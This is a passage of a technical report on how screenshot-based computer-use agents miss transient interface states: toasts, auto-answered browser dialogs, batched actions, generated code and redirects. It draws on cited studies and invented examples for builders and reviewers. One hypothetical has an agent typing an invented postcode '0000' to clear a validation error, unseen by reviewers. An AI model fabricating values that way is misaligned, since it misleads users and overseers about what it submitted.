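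Some messages also require a response while they are open, such as a click on Undo. If the agent needs $r$ seconds from capturing a frame to completing its click, the chance of responding in time is at most $(d - r)/T$ or 1, whichever is smaller, and zero when $r$ is at least $d$. With the timing from the first section, where $r$ is 3 seconds and $T$ is 5, the frames capture 80% of 4-second messages that appear independently of the screenshot schedule, but the agent can respond to only 20% of them in time.

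In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B could click a notification that closed after 4 seconds. Its click took 5.3 seconds to arrive. The agent succeeded in all 100 trials when the interface paused while the model was computing, and in none when the interface kept running. Chen and Wang call this kind of failure *late*, and reserve *missed* for information that disappears before the agent observes it. A reviewer who finds the notification in a frame can rule out a miss, but the agent may still have had no chance to respond.

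All of these formulas give the share of messages that the harness misses. Estimating the number missed per run also requires knowing how many messages appear, and there is no good published figure for that. Neither Li and Shi nor Chen and Wang measured how often short-lived messages occur in real agent runs. Both built the messages into test tasks, so their failure rates show how agents cope with such messages, not how common they are. Ordinary benchmark logs are unlikely to provide this figure. In Chen and Wang's comparison, none of the nine benchmarks that run agents step by step on live software records when the interface changed. Five record no timing, two record only the total running time, and two record when the agent acted.

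A builder can estimate the rate for a particular application from the frames. If the frames from several runs show eight different 4-second messages, and the chance of capturing each was 62%, then about 13 appeared and the harness missed about five. A message that appears in two consecutive frames counts once. The estimate is rough with so few messages, and it works only when their timing is unrelated to the agent's. A toast that always closes before a batch ends will never appear in the frames, so finding it requires a continuous screen recording or a log from the application.

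## Toasts, banners and dialogs that close before the next frame

The consequences of missing a message depend on what it contained and on whether the agent or a reviewer can still find that information in the application. An estimate of how many messages the agent missed doesn't reflect this, because it counts a routine "Saved" the same as a notice of a failed payment. An agent that missed five "Saved" messages lost nothing if the application did save the records.

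The table gives an invented example of each kind of message that tends to matter. In every row, the frames before and after the message could come from a run in which nothing went wrong.

| Missed message | Frame before | Frame after | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial failure: "47 of 50 contacts imported" | import page | contact list with new names | total number of contacts; an import log, if there is one |
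| Offer to undo: "Email sent. Undo" | finished draft | inbox | Sent folder, but the email has gone |
| One-time value: "Your reference is 4471-K" | completed form | home page | order history or a confirmation email |
| Request for consent: "Allow this site to use your location?" | a page | the same page | the browser's site settings |
| News from someone else: "Maria is editing this document" | a document | the same document | version history, once Maria has changed something |

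A partial failure is usually harder to discover than a complete one. If the whole import had failed, the next frame would show no new contacts. With 47 of 50 imported, the top of the list looks right, and an agent that checks its work may stop after finding the first few names. Someone who knew the expected total would notice the problem, but the names of the three rejected contacts may have appeared only in the message.

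Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built 149 desktop tasks with events scripted to happen between screenshots, including warnings, login failures and configuration errors. In one task, a "Cache Error" prompt appears and disappears between two frames. Ordinary screenshot agents missed it and kept clicking Login. Liu and colleagues' agent, which works from a video of the session, found the prompt, clicked Refresh and finished the task. Repeated identical clicks on an unchanging page may therefore mean that the agent missed an error, although clicks that land beside the button look much the same in the record.

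An agent that misses an offer to undo an action can often still find out what happened, but too late to use the offer. For example, an email remains visible in the Sent folder after the chance to stop it has passed. Similarly, a warning such as "You are editing the live version" is of little use to an agent that finds it in a log after publishing. Deletions are often less serious because many applications keep deleted items in a trash folder for a while.

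Most reference numbers are easy to look up later, but some values appear only once. Many services show a new API key (a password for programs) a single time and store it in a form they can't convert back. If the message with the key closes between frames, the agent has to create a second key, and the first stays valid until someone revokes it. A reviewer can check any number the agent reports against the frames and text the model received. If the number appears in none of them, the agent didn't read it from the application.

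Consent requests can disappear because they close unanswered, or because someone set the browser to answer them in advance. *Automatic popup dismissal*, a help page for the software-testing service mabl, explains that the service's browsers run as if the user had already granted the permissions websites request. This is reasonable in a test with made-up data. If a builder copied the setting into an agent that works in a real person's account, a website could read that person's location without a request appearing on the screen. The browser's site settings may show that the permission exists, but not who agreed to it. Saving those settings before and after the run at least shows which permissions changed.

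Updates from other people usually leave a record, as new mail does in the inbox. Notices about who is present usually don't, and an agent that misses "Maria is editing this document" may overwrite Maria's work. Updates can also move what the agent was about to click. A new email pushes the others down a row, so a click aimed at the top message opens the wrong one. Liu and colleagues put this in a separate category, in which inboxes, feeds and search results change during the task and the agent has to choose by recency, rank or price instead of position.

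### When a toast only repeats the page

Toasts often only repeat what the page shows anyway. For example, "Added to cart" appears beside a cart whose count has just gone from 2 to 3, and the next frame shows the 3. W3C's exemption for toasts, described in the previous section, relies on the same idea.

However, design advice doesn't limit toasts to repeating information shown elsewhere. QA.tech, a software-testing company, recommends them for success messages, warnings and informational alerts. It advises developers to put validation errors next to the form field and to use a separate screen or panel to confirm destructive actions. In an application that follows this advice, the next frame will probably show a validation error, such as a missing postcode, but a warning may appear only in the toast.

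The reply fails when the page looks the same after success and after failure. The delivery-address form shows the new address because the agent typed it there, whether or not the server stored it. Some applications also update the page before the server answers, so that they feel faster. When the agent drags a task to the "Done" column, the task appears there before the server has accepted the change. If the server rejects it, the task moves back to its old column and a toast gives the reason. A frame taken before the rejection shows the task in "Done", although the change won't be saved. If the next frame comes after the toast closes, it shows the task in its old column with no explanation, and the agent may conclude that it dragged the task badly.

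Repeating the information on a page doesn't help either if the agent leaves that page. For example, the cart count is still correct after the agent moves to another website, but no later frame shows it.

There is no good published count of how many toasts are redundant, and the share probably varies so much between applications that an average would be of little use. For a single application, a builder can find out directly:

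1. Search the source code, or the file of translated interface text, for the messages that the application shows as toasts.
2. For each one, note where else the same information appears ten seconds later.
3. Without access to the code, trigger the common messages by hand, then repeat the actions with the network disconnected to see some of the errors.

The messages with no second location are the ones worth extra effort to capture.

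### Dialogs that software answers

A dialog normally stays open until someone answers it, but automation software controlling a browser may answer it within a fraction of a second.

The browser draws four JavaScript dialogs for a page. `alert` shows a message with an OK button, `confirm` adds a Cancel button, `prompt` asks for some text, and `beforeunload` warns users that they are about to leave a page with unsaved changes. According to Chrome for Developers' *Chromium policy on JavaScript dialogs*, the browser has to pause the page's scripts until it gets a response, so an automated browser with nobody watching can get stuck. agent-browser, a browser tool for agents, used to hang this way until a person intervened, according to Tate's *Add auto-dismissal for alert and beforeunload dialogs*.

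Many tools avoid the problem by answering dialogs automatically, but some *accept* them (click OK) and others *dismiss* them (click Cancel). The difference hardly matters for an `alert`, but accepting a dialog that asks "Delete 14 records?" deletes the records.

Playwright, a widely used browser automation library, dismisses dialogs by default, according to its *Dialogs* documentation. A developer can change this by registering a listener, a function that runs whenever a dialog opens. The listener must then accept or dismiss the dialog. If it only logs the text, the dialog stays open and the click that opened it never finishes. A developer who adds logging to find out about dialogs can easily cause this.

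Automatically dismissing dialogs can make an ordinary task impossible. In *JavaScript Confirm method always dismissed*, a question on the Robot Framework forum, a page showed a confirmation dialog with the text "The selected documents will now be finalized!" Playwright dismissed the dialog every time, so the page never finalized the documents. An agent in this position would see the same list of documents after every click.

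Browser drivers that follow the WebDriver standard also dismiss dialogs by default, but they report it. According to makandra's *How to configure Selenium WebDriver to not automatically close alerts*, a driver that encounters a dialog while attempting an action dismisses it and then raises an error. By then the program can't bring the dialog back. The error may appear in the log beside the action after the one that opened the dialog, so a reviewer should look one line earlier for the cause. MDN's *browsingContext.handleUserPrompt command* describes the newer WebDriver BiDi protocol, in which the program can listen for a dialog to open and answer it.

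Older code from Browser Use, which makes an open-source browser agent, accepts all these dialogs. Suppose an agent has to delete ten duplicate records. It ticks "Select all", which also selects four hidden archived records, and clicks Delete. The times below are invented, except for the quarter-second delay before the dialog is accepted, which comes from the code.

```
time      on the screen                    session record
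0.0 s     ten records, all ticked          frame 1
2.8 s     ten records, all ticked          action: click "Delete"
3.0 s     dialog "Delete 14 records?"      -
3.25 s    dialog closes                    -
3.5 s     empty list                       -
5.0 s     empty list                       frame 2
```

Between the two frames, the following happens:

1. The page's script calls `confirm` and pauses.
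2. Chrome notifies the automation software that a dialog has opened and passes on its type and text.
3. The software writes the text to the program's log and starts its dialog handler.
4. The handler waits 0.25 seconds, "to look more human" according to a comment in the code, and accepts the dialog.
5. The page's script continues as if a person had clicked OK, and the application deletes all 14 records.
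6. The harness takes frame 2, which shows an empty list, as the model expected.

The number 14 appeared only in the dialog. The action list contains a click on Delete but no answer to the dialog, because the model never gave one. A reviewer who knows about the dialog but not the software might reasonably conclude that the agent read the warning and ignored it.

The program's log, if someone kept it, still contains the dialog's text, but it can be confusing. After the handler accepts the dialog, another part of the same code tries to accept it again. The second attempt probably fails because the dialog has already closed, and the code then logs "Failed to accept dialog". A reviewer could take that line as evidence that nobody confirmed the deletion.

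With Playwright's default, the same click would delete nothing. Frame 2 would still show the ten ticked records, and the model might well click Delete again.

This older design may not match a current installation. Zunic (2026), in *browser-use 1.0.8*, describes a rebuilt version from November 2026 in which the model writes Python code that controls Chrome directly. The release page gives no default for dialogs. It does advise developers to install an exact version because releases can change how things work, and the version number belongs in the session record for the same reason. A page with one button is enough to test any tool:

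```html
<button onclick="this.textContent =
  confirm('Delete 14 records?') ? 'accepted' : 'dismissed'">
  Delete
</button>
```

After the agent clicks the button, the button's label shows how the software answered the dialog. If the click hangs or the model receives the dialog's question, the tool left the dialog open.

Several tools made for agents now let the model decide whether to accept or dismiss a dialog. According to Playwright's *Dialogs* page for its agent tools, an open dialog blocks every other tool, and each refused call returns the dialog's type and text. The model has to respond by calling `browser_handle_dialog`, so the record includes both the dialog's text and the model's response. This design is safer for any action that deletes, pays or sends something, although it requires at least one extra model call per dialog.

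Vercel Labs' agent-browser automatically accepts `alert` and `beforeunload` dialogs but requires an explicit command for `confirm` and `prompt`, according to the March 2026 release note *agent-browser@0.23.1*. The note calls this "auto-dismissal", but accepting a `beforeunload` dialog ("Leave this page?") means leaving the page. If the agent was filling in a form, the frames would show the half-completed form and then the next page, and the text in the form may be gone. Developers can turn the automatic handling off.

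According to Nous Research's *Browser CDP Supervisor* documentation, the Hermes agent by default waits up to 300 seconds for the model to answer a dialog, then dismisses it. Hermes also keeps a list of up to 20 recently closed dialogs, with their text, their opening and closing times, and whether the agent, an automatic policy, the timeout or the browser service closed them. This is nearly everything a reviewer needs, but Hermes keeps the list only in memory, so the harness has to save it before the session ends.

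Nous Research found that Browserbase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud, dismisses dialogs within about 10 milliseconds, too fast for Hermes to respond. On Browserbase, Hermes therefore replaces the page's `alert`, `confirm` and `prompt` functions with its own script, which sends the question to Hermes and pauses the page until Hermes answers. The browser then draws no dialog, so even a continuous screen recording would not show one.

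| Tool | Default answer to `confirm` | What the model's input or actions show |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright, library | Cancel | nothing |
| WebDriver, as described by makandra | Cancel | an error, if the harness passes it on |
| Browser Use, older code | OK | nothing |
| Playwright, tools for agents | the model decides | the question and the answer |
| Vercel Labs, agent-browser 0.23.1 | the model decides | the command that answers |
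| Nous Research, Hermes | the model decides; Cancel after 300 s | the question and the answer |

Testing services also have default answers to dialogs. Datadog's browser tests accept `confirm` dialogs and, in Chrome and Edge, type "Lorem Ipsum" into `prompt` dialogs. If a builder reuses a test setup for an agent, dialogs will get the same answers, and a folder named "Lorem Ipsum" would be a fairly clear sign that this had happened.

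None of this applies to dialogs that the page itself draws in HTML. The Chromium team recommends these over the browser's own dialogs, and many applications use them. A page-drawn "Delete 14 records?" dialog stays open until the agent clicks something, so the next frame normally shows it. You can find out which type an application uses by opening the dialog by hand and trying to select text on the page behind it or scroll that page with a script. Only the browser's own dialog stops the page's scripts.

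### Dialogs and menus outside the page image

A frame that shows only the page misses more than the drop-down menus mentioned in the first section. Login boxes, permission requests and JavaScript dialogs are not part of the page's HTML, as mabl points out, and neither are file choosers or offers to save a password. The display-time formulas do not apply to any of these.

In Anthropic's menu example, the model clicks a box labelled "Country" and the menu opens, but the next frame shows the box still closed. The model clicks again, which may close the menu, and receives the same image. In the record, the model appears to be failing at a simple task, but it can't see the menu it needs.

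Anthropic suggests using the keyboard, running JavaScript or changing the page's contents directly in such cases. The keyboard is probably the best thing to try first for a menu. The model can focus the box, type "Ger" and press Enter, and the next frame will show "Germany" in the closed box. If a script sets the value, the box may show "Germany" without running the page code that normally responds to a user's choice. The list of states or postcode rules for Germany might then not load.

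On an ordinary desktop, capturing the whole display solves the problem of menus and dialogs missing from screenshots. A browser running without a display has no such image to capture, so the harness needs notifications from the browser instead. A builder can find out what the screenshots miss by opening a menu, a permission request and a file chooser by hand, and taking a frame each time with the agent's own capture function.

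Conversely, someone watching the live browser can see marks that the model never receives. The current version of browser-use draws orange brackets for a second around whatever the agent clicks, but keeps them out of the agent's screenshots. These brackets are harmless, but a study of real agent software found that an overlay that takes clicks is harmful.

### Failures in 40 open-source agents

In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (October 2026), Shao, Liu and colleagues examined 40 open-source applications in which a model operates a graphical interface. They chose these from about 500 GitHub projects and used the versions current on January 1, 2026. Sixteen were web agents, 17 were desktop agents and seven were mobile agents. Fifty-eight percent of the 40 observed the interface only through screenshots.

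Shao and colleagues collected about 2,000 issue reports and narrowed them to 208 candidates with keywords, a language model and manual review. Half of these were closed, so the researchers could check the developers' discussions and fixes. They derived 62 tasks from the open ones and ran each task 20 times. This work confirmed 99 defects. They then looked for each defect in the other 39 applications, reproduced the failures they found, and ended up with 335.

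One of the 11 defect patterns Shao and colleagues identify is the *state exposure gap*, in which the tools for observing the interface leave out something that could affect the next action, such as an open dialog, a window in front of the target or the fact that a table scrolls sideways. It occurred in seven applications (18%): three web, two desktop and two mobile agents. They report that when a dialog or a temporary state such as loading hid the controls the agent needed, some tools could not represent it and kept describing the page underneath.

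The 18% includes other problems, so the share of agents that miss dialogs could be much lower. Shao and colleagues don't count the dialog cases separately, and none of their named examples of the gap is about dialogs. In UI-TARS-desktop, the agent's own transparent status window lay over the Send button in WhatsApp. The button was visible in the screenshot, but the status window received the click and the message was never sent. Another agent always reported a display of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size, and a third agent missed a table column that it could have reached by scrolling.

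The state exposure gap also accounts for only about 4% of the 335 failures. Shao and colleagues attribute 88 failures to observation, and their averages for the other two observation patterns imply 35 and 39 cases, which leaves 14 for this one.

Such a study probably undercounts vanished messages, though, because it started from problems that users had noticed and reported. A toast that closes between two frames leaves a user little to report, especially if the agent then announces success. Of the 335 failures, 119 produced wrong behavior without a crash or any other signal that stopped the run. The sample is also limited to open-source software from the start of 2026, so it is a poor guide to how often current commercial agents fail this way.

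Shao and colleagues found a separate pattern, which they call *temporal feedback mismatch*, in eight applications (20%). These applications report success or capture the page before the interface has finished updating. The agent framework cua, for instance, counted a key press as successful before the operating system had redrawn the screen, so the next observation still showed the old state.

In the most common pattern, found in 26 applications (65%), agents repeated an action without checking whether it had changed anything, much like the agents that kept clicking Login after missing the "Cache Error" message. A harness that compares successive frames and stops after a few identical results can limit the damage and show a reviewer where to look, though it won't recover the missing message.

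In one of these cases, the agent computer_use_ootb opened a drop-down list called "Numbers Covered", but its screenshot tool collapsed the list before the agent could choose an option. The agent kept reopening the list, and each new screenshot collapsed it again, indefinitely. Taking screenshots more often would not have helped. A builder can test for this by opening a menu by hand, triggering the harness's screenshot function and checking whether the menu is still open.

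## Multi-action steps, form values and redirects

An agent's own actions also remove things from the screen. When a screenshot is taken only after several actions, each action can overwrite what the previous one produced. Most of these losses are harmless, such as a menu that opened and closed, but occasionally what disappears is the only evidence of what the agent sent to a server.

### One batch, action by action

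Suppose an agent has to send a replacement bank card to Anna Berg in Oslo by express delivery. Its latest frame shows a list of past parcels, and the model returns five actions in one step. (The form is invented.)

| Action | State just after the action | What the closing frame retains |
|---|---|---|
| Click "New parcel" | an empty form, with service "Standard" and a tick beside "Signature on delivery" | nothing |
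| Type "Anna Berg" | "Anna Berg" in the recipient box, above the suggestions "Anna Berger, Graz" and "Anna Berg, Oslo" | nothing |
| Press Enter | "Anna Berger" in the box, with an address in Graz | nothing |
| Set the service to "Express" | the price rises from €9 to €21 and the signature tick disappears | the price |
| Click "Send" | "Sending…", then the list of parcels | "Parcel 2291 booked, €21" |

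The card is on its way to the wrong person, but the final frame looks like a success. The action list reinforces that impression because it contains the right name. A reviewer who reads `type "Anna Berg"` has no reason to suspect that Enter accepted the first suggestion and replaced the text. No action in the list changes the signature box, which the page cleared by itself because the express service doesn't offer signatures.

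The same five actions could have ended differently. The suggestions come from a server, and if they had arrived a few tenths of a second later, there would have been no list when the agent pressed Enter. In many web forms, pressing Enter in a text box submits the form. If that had happened here and the server had accepted the form without an address, the parcel would have gone by standard delivery. The agent's last two actions would have been applied to whatever page came next. Replaying the actions afterwards is therefore a poor way to find out what happened.

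Even the typed text can differ from the log. Aggarwal and colleagues ran 94 kinds of keyboard and mouse input through a common set of automation tools, and 11 failed. For example, accented letters vanished, and a request to type "<" produced ">". They also found a harness that silently dropped every tool call after the first. A log that records only what the model requested shows none of these errors.

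Ending the batch before "Send" would have helped with most of this. A frame of the completed form shows the recipient, the address and the service, so the model can correct them before it sends anything. The extra step adds about five seconds, based on the timings in the first section. The frame would still show an empty signature box, with no sign that it had been ticked a second earlier.

### Values that matter before the form is sent

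In the simplest kind of web form, the browser sends nothing the agent enters until the agent submits the form, and then it sends only the values the fields hold at that moment. So text that the agent typed and deleted before submitting never leaves the machine.

Many pages send typed text sooner than that. The parcel form had to send "Anna Berg" to a server to get its suggestions, and probably sent some of the partial spellings too. If an agent types a password into such a box by mistake and deletes it half a second later, the server may already have it. OpenAI tells developers that typing sensitive information into a form counts as transmitting it, so the agent has to ask for the user's approval before typing it.

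| Between the frames | Only the submitted value counts if | The earlier state matters if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent types text, then overwrites it | the browser holds the text until submission | the page saves drafts or looks the text up |
| A suggestion replaces the typed text | the agent checks the result before submitting | choosing it already loads or shares someone's record |
| The agent ticks a box, then unticks it | the box belongs to an unsent form | it is a switch that works at once, such as "Make this folder public" |
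| A validation message appears, then clears | the agent corrected a typing error | the agent cleared it with an invented value |
| A choice resets another field | the new default is also right | the page acts on the choice at once, for example by canceling a booking |
| The agent passes through a page of a multi-page form | the last page sends everything together | "Next" reserves a seat or starts a credit check |

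A validation message can show why an agent entered a value. Suppose the form rejects an empty postcode, the agent types "0000", and the message disappears. The next frame shows a form with no errors, so without a record of the message, the reviewer can't tell that the agent made up the postcode to clear the error.

Choosing a suggestion often sets a hidden customer number as well as the visible name. If two customers are called Anna Berg, the box looks the same whichever one the agent chose, but the parcel goes to the one whose number was set. A frame of the completed form won't show which one that was unless it includes the address.

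A change that the agent reverses can still have consequences. An agent might assign a support ticket to Maria by mistake and move it to Omar a second later. The ticket now shows Omar, but Maria has already received an email about it. Comparing the application's data before and after the run would miss the brief assignment to Maria. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 94 mock web applications for training agents, each of which can list the differences between its initial and current state. A box that the agent ticks and then unticks leaves no entry in that list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that checking only the end state cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive route to the same result.

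One of their published runs shows how such a route can arise. The agent had to change the vendor of certain products in a mock online shop and add a sentence to the end of their descriptions. For the first product, it planned to select the whole description and replace it. This part of the run had a frame after every step, so the record still contained the original wording. If the agent had opened the product, replaced the text and saved it in one batch, a reviewer might have had no frame to check the retyped part against.

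A builder can find out which fields send requests early without reading any code. They can open the network panel in the browser's developer tools, type into a field without submitting the form, and watch for new requests. The same test works for switches and for the "Next" button of a multi-page form. An action that sends a request should have its own frame, especially if the field may hold private information.

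### The batching trade-off

Batching actions reduces the number of model calls, but Anthropic warns in its May 2026 guidance that errors can compound. If one action fails to make a change that a later action depends on, the rest of the batch still runs, but on a different screen from the one the model expected.

Wang and colleagues give an example from their trained agent, a batch that clicks File, then Export, then PDF. When the model chooses the click on PDF, it has not received any frame that shows that menu item. The click becomes valid only if the two earlier clicks work as the model expects. It is not stale in Su and colleagues' sense, because it was never valid on the model's frame.

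The rule that a harness must stop at the first failed action has limited use, because the harness counts a click as successful if the mouse moved and the button went down and up. When a click lands on an empty part of the window, the harness still reports "OK" and types the next string into whichever field has the focus.

A rough calculation shows why batching is still attractive. Suppose each of $n$ actions misses with probability $q$, independently of the others, and $R$ is the extra time needed to repair an error that the agent discovers only at the end of the batch. If the batch saves $S$ seconds, it is faster on average when

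$$\left(1-(1-q)^n\right)R < S.$$

If each of five actions has a 2% chance of missing (an invented figure), at least one misses in 9.6% of batches. Using the earlier timings, five one-action steps take 25 seconds and a batch of five takes 5.8, so $S$ is 19.2 seconds. The batch is faster unless the average repair takes more than 200 seconds. Retyping a field takes much less than that, but recovering a bank card from Graz takes days and happens only if somebody notices the mistake.

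So it makes sense to divide a batch before an action that is hard to reverse, and to ask for a person's approval there. Anthropic recommends checking before each action because a batch can complete a multistep action in one turn. If the user approves the parcel batch only at the start, they approve a plan to send a card to Anna Berg. Requesting approval just before "Send" lets them look at the form and see that it contains "Anna Berger" instead.

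The check is harder to implement than it sounds because the model's action may be only a click at a pair of coordinates, with no indication that "Send" is there. The harness has to look up the control at those coordinates after the preceding actions have run, since they may have moved or replaced it. Key presses need the same check because Enter can submit a form. Where the lookup isn't reliable, limiting the model to one action per turn on payment and account pages is cruder but will often be good enough.

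### Batch sizes and success rates

Aggarwal and colleagues counted actions and batches for 56 combinations of model, harness and settings, each on 50 OSWorld tasks. The last column below is the ratio of the two averages.

| Model and setting | Batches per task | Actions per task | Actions per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 16.60 | 20.02 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 14.04 | 23.80 | 1.7 |
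| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 5.86 | 19.10 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 12.72 | 42.64 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3, maximum effort, "batched" | 11.70 | 53.58 | 4.6 |
| Kimi K3, high effort, "single" | 8.92 | 113.60 | 12.7 |

The last row has the largest batches even though its setting is called "single". The name means one tool call per turn, but that call can be a block of code containing many clicks. A reviewer who sees "single" in a configuration file therefore can't assume there is a frame after every action.

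Batches are also more uneven than averages suggest. Wang and colleagues analyzed 22,361 steps by one of their trained agents, which averaged 1.41 actions per step. About 70% of the steps had a single action, 27% had two and fewer than 4% had more. More than half of the batches consisted of typing followed by a key press. 91% of left clicks were the only action in their step, compared with 14% of typing actions. This agent therefore usually got a new frame after a click, but rarely got one directly after typing. When the key is Enter, the page may have already sent the text by the next frame.

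During reinforcement learning, the agent went from about one action per step to between 1.4 and 1.9 without being told to, probably because runs that finished within the step limit earned more reward. Its runs became 33% to 45% shorter at the same level of performance. A builder who measured actions per frame on one version of a model should therefore measure again after an update.

Wang and colleagues report that the agent did not batch actions with uncertain results, such as waiting for a network response or dealing with a dialog. But their mock websites have no realistic network delays or rare server failures, so an agent trained on them may treat an action as predictable when it isn't on a real website.

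Aggarwal and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how batching affects success. They ran GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, first with its usual batches and then with a harness that blocked each further action until the agent retrieved a new screenshot. It scored 91.6% both ways, but took 183 seconds per task with single actions, compared with 127 with batches. Kimi K3 scored two to four points higher with batches at low and maximum effort, and two to four points lower at high effort. Those differences may well be noise, because two points is one task out of 50.

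These results suggest that batching reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary desktop tasks. They don't show how much happened unseen during those tasks, because OSWorld scores whether the task was completed, and a run might pass even if the agent emailed the wrong colleague. Taking one action at a time gives a fuller record. If each batch produced one frame, Astra's frames were about 18 seconds apart with batches and 11 without. For messages unrelated to the agent's timing, the formula then gives at most a 23% chance of capturing a 4-second message with batches and 36% without.

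### What generated code hides

A fixed list of actions is at least a complete account of what the model requested. A program is not, because its loops and conditions play out only when it runs. Here is an invented example that sends several parcels:

```python
for name in names:
    fill_form(name)
    for attempt in range(3):
        click("Send")
        if visible("Similar parcel found"):
            click("Send anyway")
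        if visible("booked"):
            break
display(screenshot())
```

With 12 names, this program clicks "Send" between 12 and 36 times. If the server takes a second to respond, "Booked" isn't on the page when the program first looks for it, so the program clicks "Send" again. The application then warns about a similar parcel, and the program clicks "Send anyway". The program may book most of the parcels twice. The model receives one image, which shows the last parcel's confirmation.

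The retry would have been reasonable if the first click had failed, but the program's text doesn't show whether it did. The text may not show the recipients either, because OpenAI's sample setup keeps variables between calls and `names` could have been set by a program the model wrote ten steps earlier.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGCUA*, an open-source system for agents that write such programs, give a formula for what the model learns after each one:

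$$o_{t+1} = \left(e_t, \{v_q(s_{t+1})\}_{q \in q_t}\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the program's output, such as printed text, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the computer when the program has finished. The set $q_t$ contains the views the model requested, which can be a screenshot, an accessibility tree, both or neither. The function $v_q$ produces each view. The formula includes nothing from the middle of the program unless the program printed it. The model also states each program's purpose before running it, but this doesn't show which branches ran.

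Some of a program's work may never appear on the screen. In OpenGCUA, a program can use shell commands, calls to online services and operations on the accessibility tree as well as clicks. Zhou and colleagues note that accessibility operations can operate a control without moving the pointer or bringing the control's window to the front. Even a continuous video of the display might show no sign of such an operation.

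Stored programs can also keep interface steps out of the log. Bai and colleagues describe agents that turn procedures they repeat into reusable functions. In one system, a function typically covers two to five interface steps. The log may then contain only the function call, such as `send_parcel("Anna Berg")`. To find out what the call did, the reviewer needs the version of the function that was current at the time.

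Builders have good reasons to accept all this. On OSWorld-v2, a set of longer desktop tasks, Zhou and colleagues' full design raised the average partial score of eight models by 19.6 points over batched clicking and typing, with 53% fewer steps. The two setups also differed in other ways, including access to the shell. When both had the same access to the screen and shell, writing programs added 6.1 points and saved 14.8% of the steps. Zhou and colleagues also let two models decide when to take screenshots, and neither model's score fell. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) found that models good at coding preferred writing scripts to calling single operations. Its framework still sends a screenshot every turn, to reduce the risk that the model reasons about a screen it hasn't been shown.

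Code can also leave a better record than clicks. A program that fills in a form can read every field back and print the values just before it clicks "Send". This takes one or two lines of code, records exact text instead of pixels, and would have revealed the Anna Berger error. Developers can include this step in the model's instructions. Confirmation checks have to go inside the functions that click and type, because a user who approves the program's text in advance has approved every branch of it.

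### Redirects

A click on a link can take the browser through several addresses before it settles. Each *redirect* sends it on to the next one, and how much of this is visible depends on the mechanism:

- The server can answer a request with another address instead of a page. The browser goes straight there and draws nothing in between, so taking frames more often won't help.
- A script on a page can load another address. The first page may be visible for a fraction of a second, or not at all.
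- A page can contain a timed refresh, such as "You will be redirected in 3 seconds". This behaves like a toast, and the chance of capturing it depends on its duration in the same way.

Most redirects are routine. They switch the browser to an encrypted connection, choose a language, or show a new page after a form is submitted so that reloading doesn't submit it twice. Signing in is different because it may send the browser through another company's website and give that site or the original one access to something.

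In this invented example, an agent signs in to a shop with an account at a company called Idento. It runs a short program that clicks the sign-in button and then clicks a button named "Allow" if one appears.

```
time     address                     on the page
0.0 s    shop.example/login          "Sign in with Idento"       frame 1
3.0 s    shop.example/start          nothing (server redirect)
3.2 s    idento.example/authorize    "Let Shop read your email
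                                      address and contacts?"
4.0 s    idento.example/authorize    program clicks "Allow"
4.2 s    shop.example/callback       nothing (server redirect)
4.4 s    partner.example/join        blank (script redirect)
4.7 s    shop.example/home           "Welcome, Anna"
6.2 s    shop.example/home           "Welcome, Anna"             frame 2
```

Both frames show the shop, but neither shows that the browser visited two other websites or that the shop can now read Anna's contacts. The program's text includes the click on "Allow" but not what it allowed. Sign-ins of this kind generally use the OAuth standard, in which the address of the permission page lists the access the site is requesting. That address is the best evidence of what the agent agreed to, but it disappeared two seconds before frame 2.

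An address bar in the screenshot shows only the address where the browser ended up, and so does the page address that Google's sample code stores with each screenshot. Neither would have recovered an address the browser passed through on the way. The back button's history is also incomplete, because it leaves out server redirects and a script can replace its own page's entry.

If Anna had approved the shop before, Idento might have skipped the consent request and sent the browser straight back. Even a video would then show no request, and the reviewer would be wrong to conclude that the agent had granted the access. Idento's account settings probably list the connected shop and its permissions. Comparing that list before and after the run would show whether anything changed, but the list would not include the visit to partner.example.

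Payments can produce similar chains, from the shop to a payment company, then to the customer's bank and back. The bank may ask for a code or approve the payment without showing a page. The final "Thank you for your order" page may not name the payment company, so the customer may first learn its name from a card statement. The page also may not mention that the "Save this card for next time" box on the payment company's page was already ticked.

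A redirect can also lose what the agent entered in a form. Suppose the shop's session has expired when the agent submits a long form. The server redirects the browser to Idento. Anna is still signed in there, so Idento immediately sends the browser back to the shop's home page. No error appears. The next frame shows the home page with Anna signed in, but the contents of the form are gone. An agent that expected to return to the home page after submitting would have no reason to resubmit the form.

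A redirect can also send form data to another company's site. After most redirects, the browser requests the next page without the form's contents, but after a 307 or 308 response, it sends the same data again to the new address. A screenshot of the completed form shows which site the agent was using, but not whether other sites also received the data.

No good published figure exists for how often agents pass through chains like these or misjudge them. Some training and test environments avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues' mock websites, for example, leave out sign-in procedures and connections to other companies, so success on them is little evidence of how an agent handles a permission page.

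For an ordinary link, a reviewer can retrace part of the chain afterwards with the command-line program curl:

```
curl -sIL https://shop.example/start
```

This prints the server's response at each address, including where it redirects next. It doesn't run page scripts or follow timed refreshes, and without the agent's cookies the server may redirect differently. Some links work only once or change something when opened, so it is safer not to try this on a link that confirms, pays or unsubscribes.

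## Taking extra frames between actions, and what it gains

A harness can take frames on its own schedule while the model is computing or a batch is running. The extra frames can go to the model, the session record or both. They nearly always help a reviewer. In the delivery-address run, one extra frame at 7 seconds would have shown why the save failed. It is less clear how much they help the model, because most experiments that added frames also changed other things.

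### Video, fixed-rate samples and pixel-change gates

The most complete option is to record video of the display. In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded people carrying out about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications at 30 frames per second. They collected about 55 hours of video, or 6 million frames, with a log of every click, drag, scroll and keystroke to the millisecond. They then extracted single frames from just before the actions that changed the interface. Screenshots can always be extracted from a video in this way, but the frames between them can't be recovered if only the screenshots were saved.

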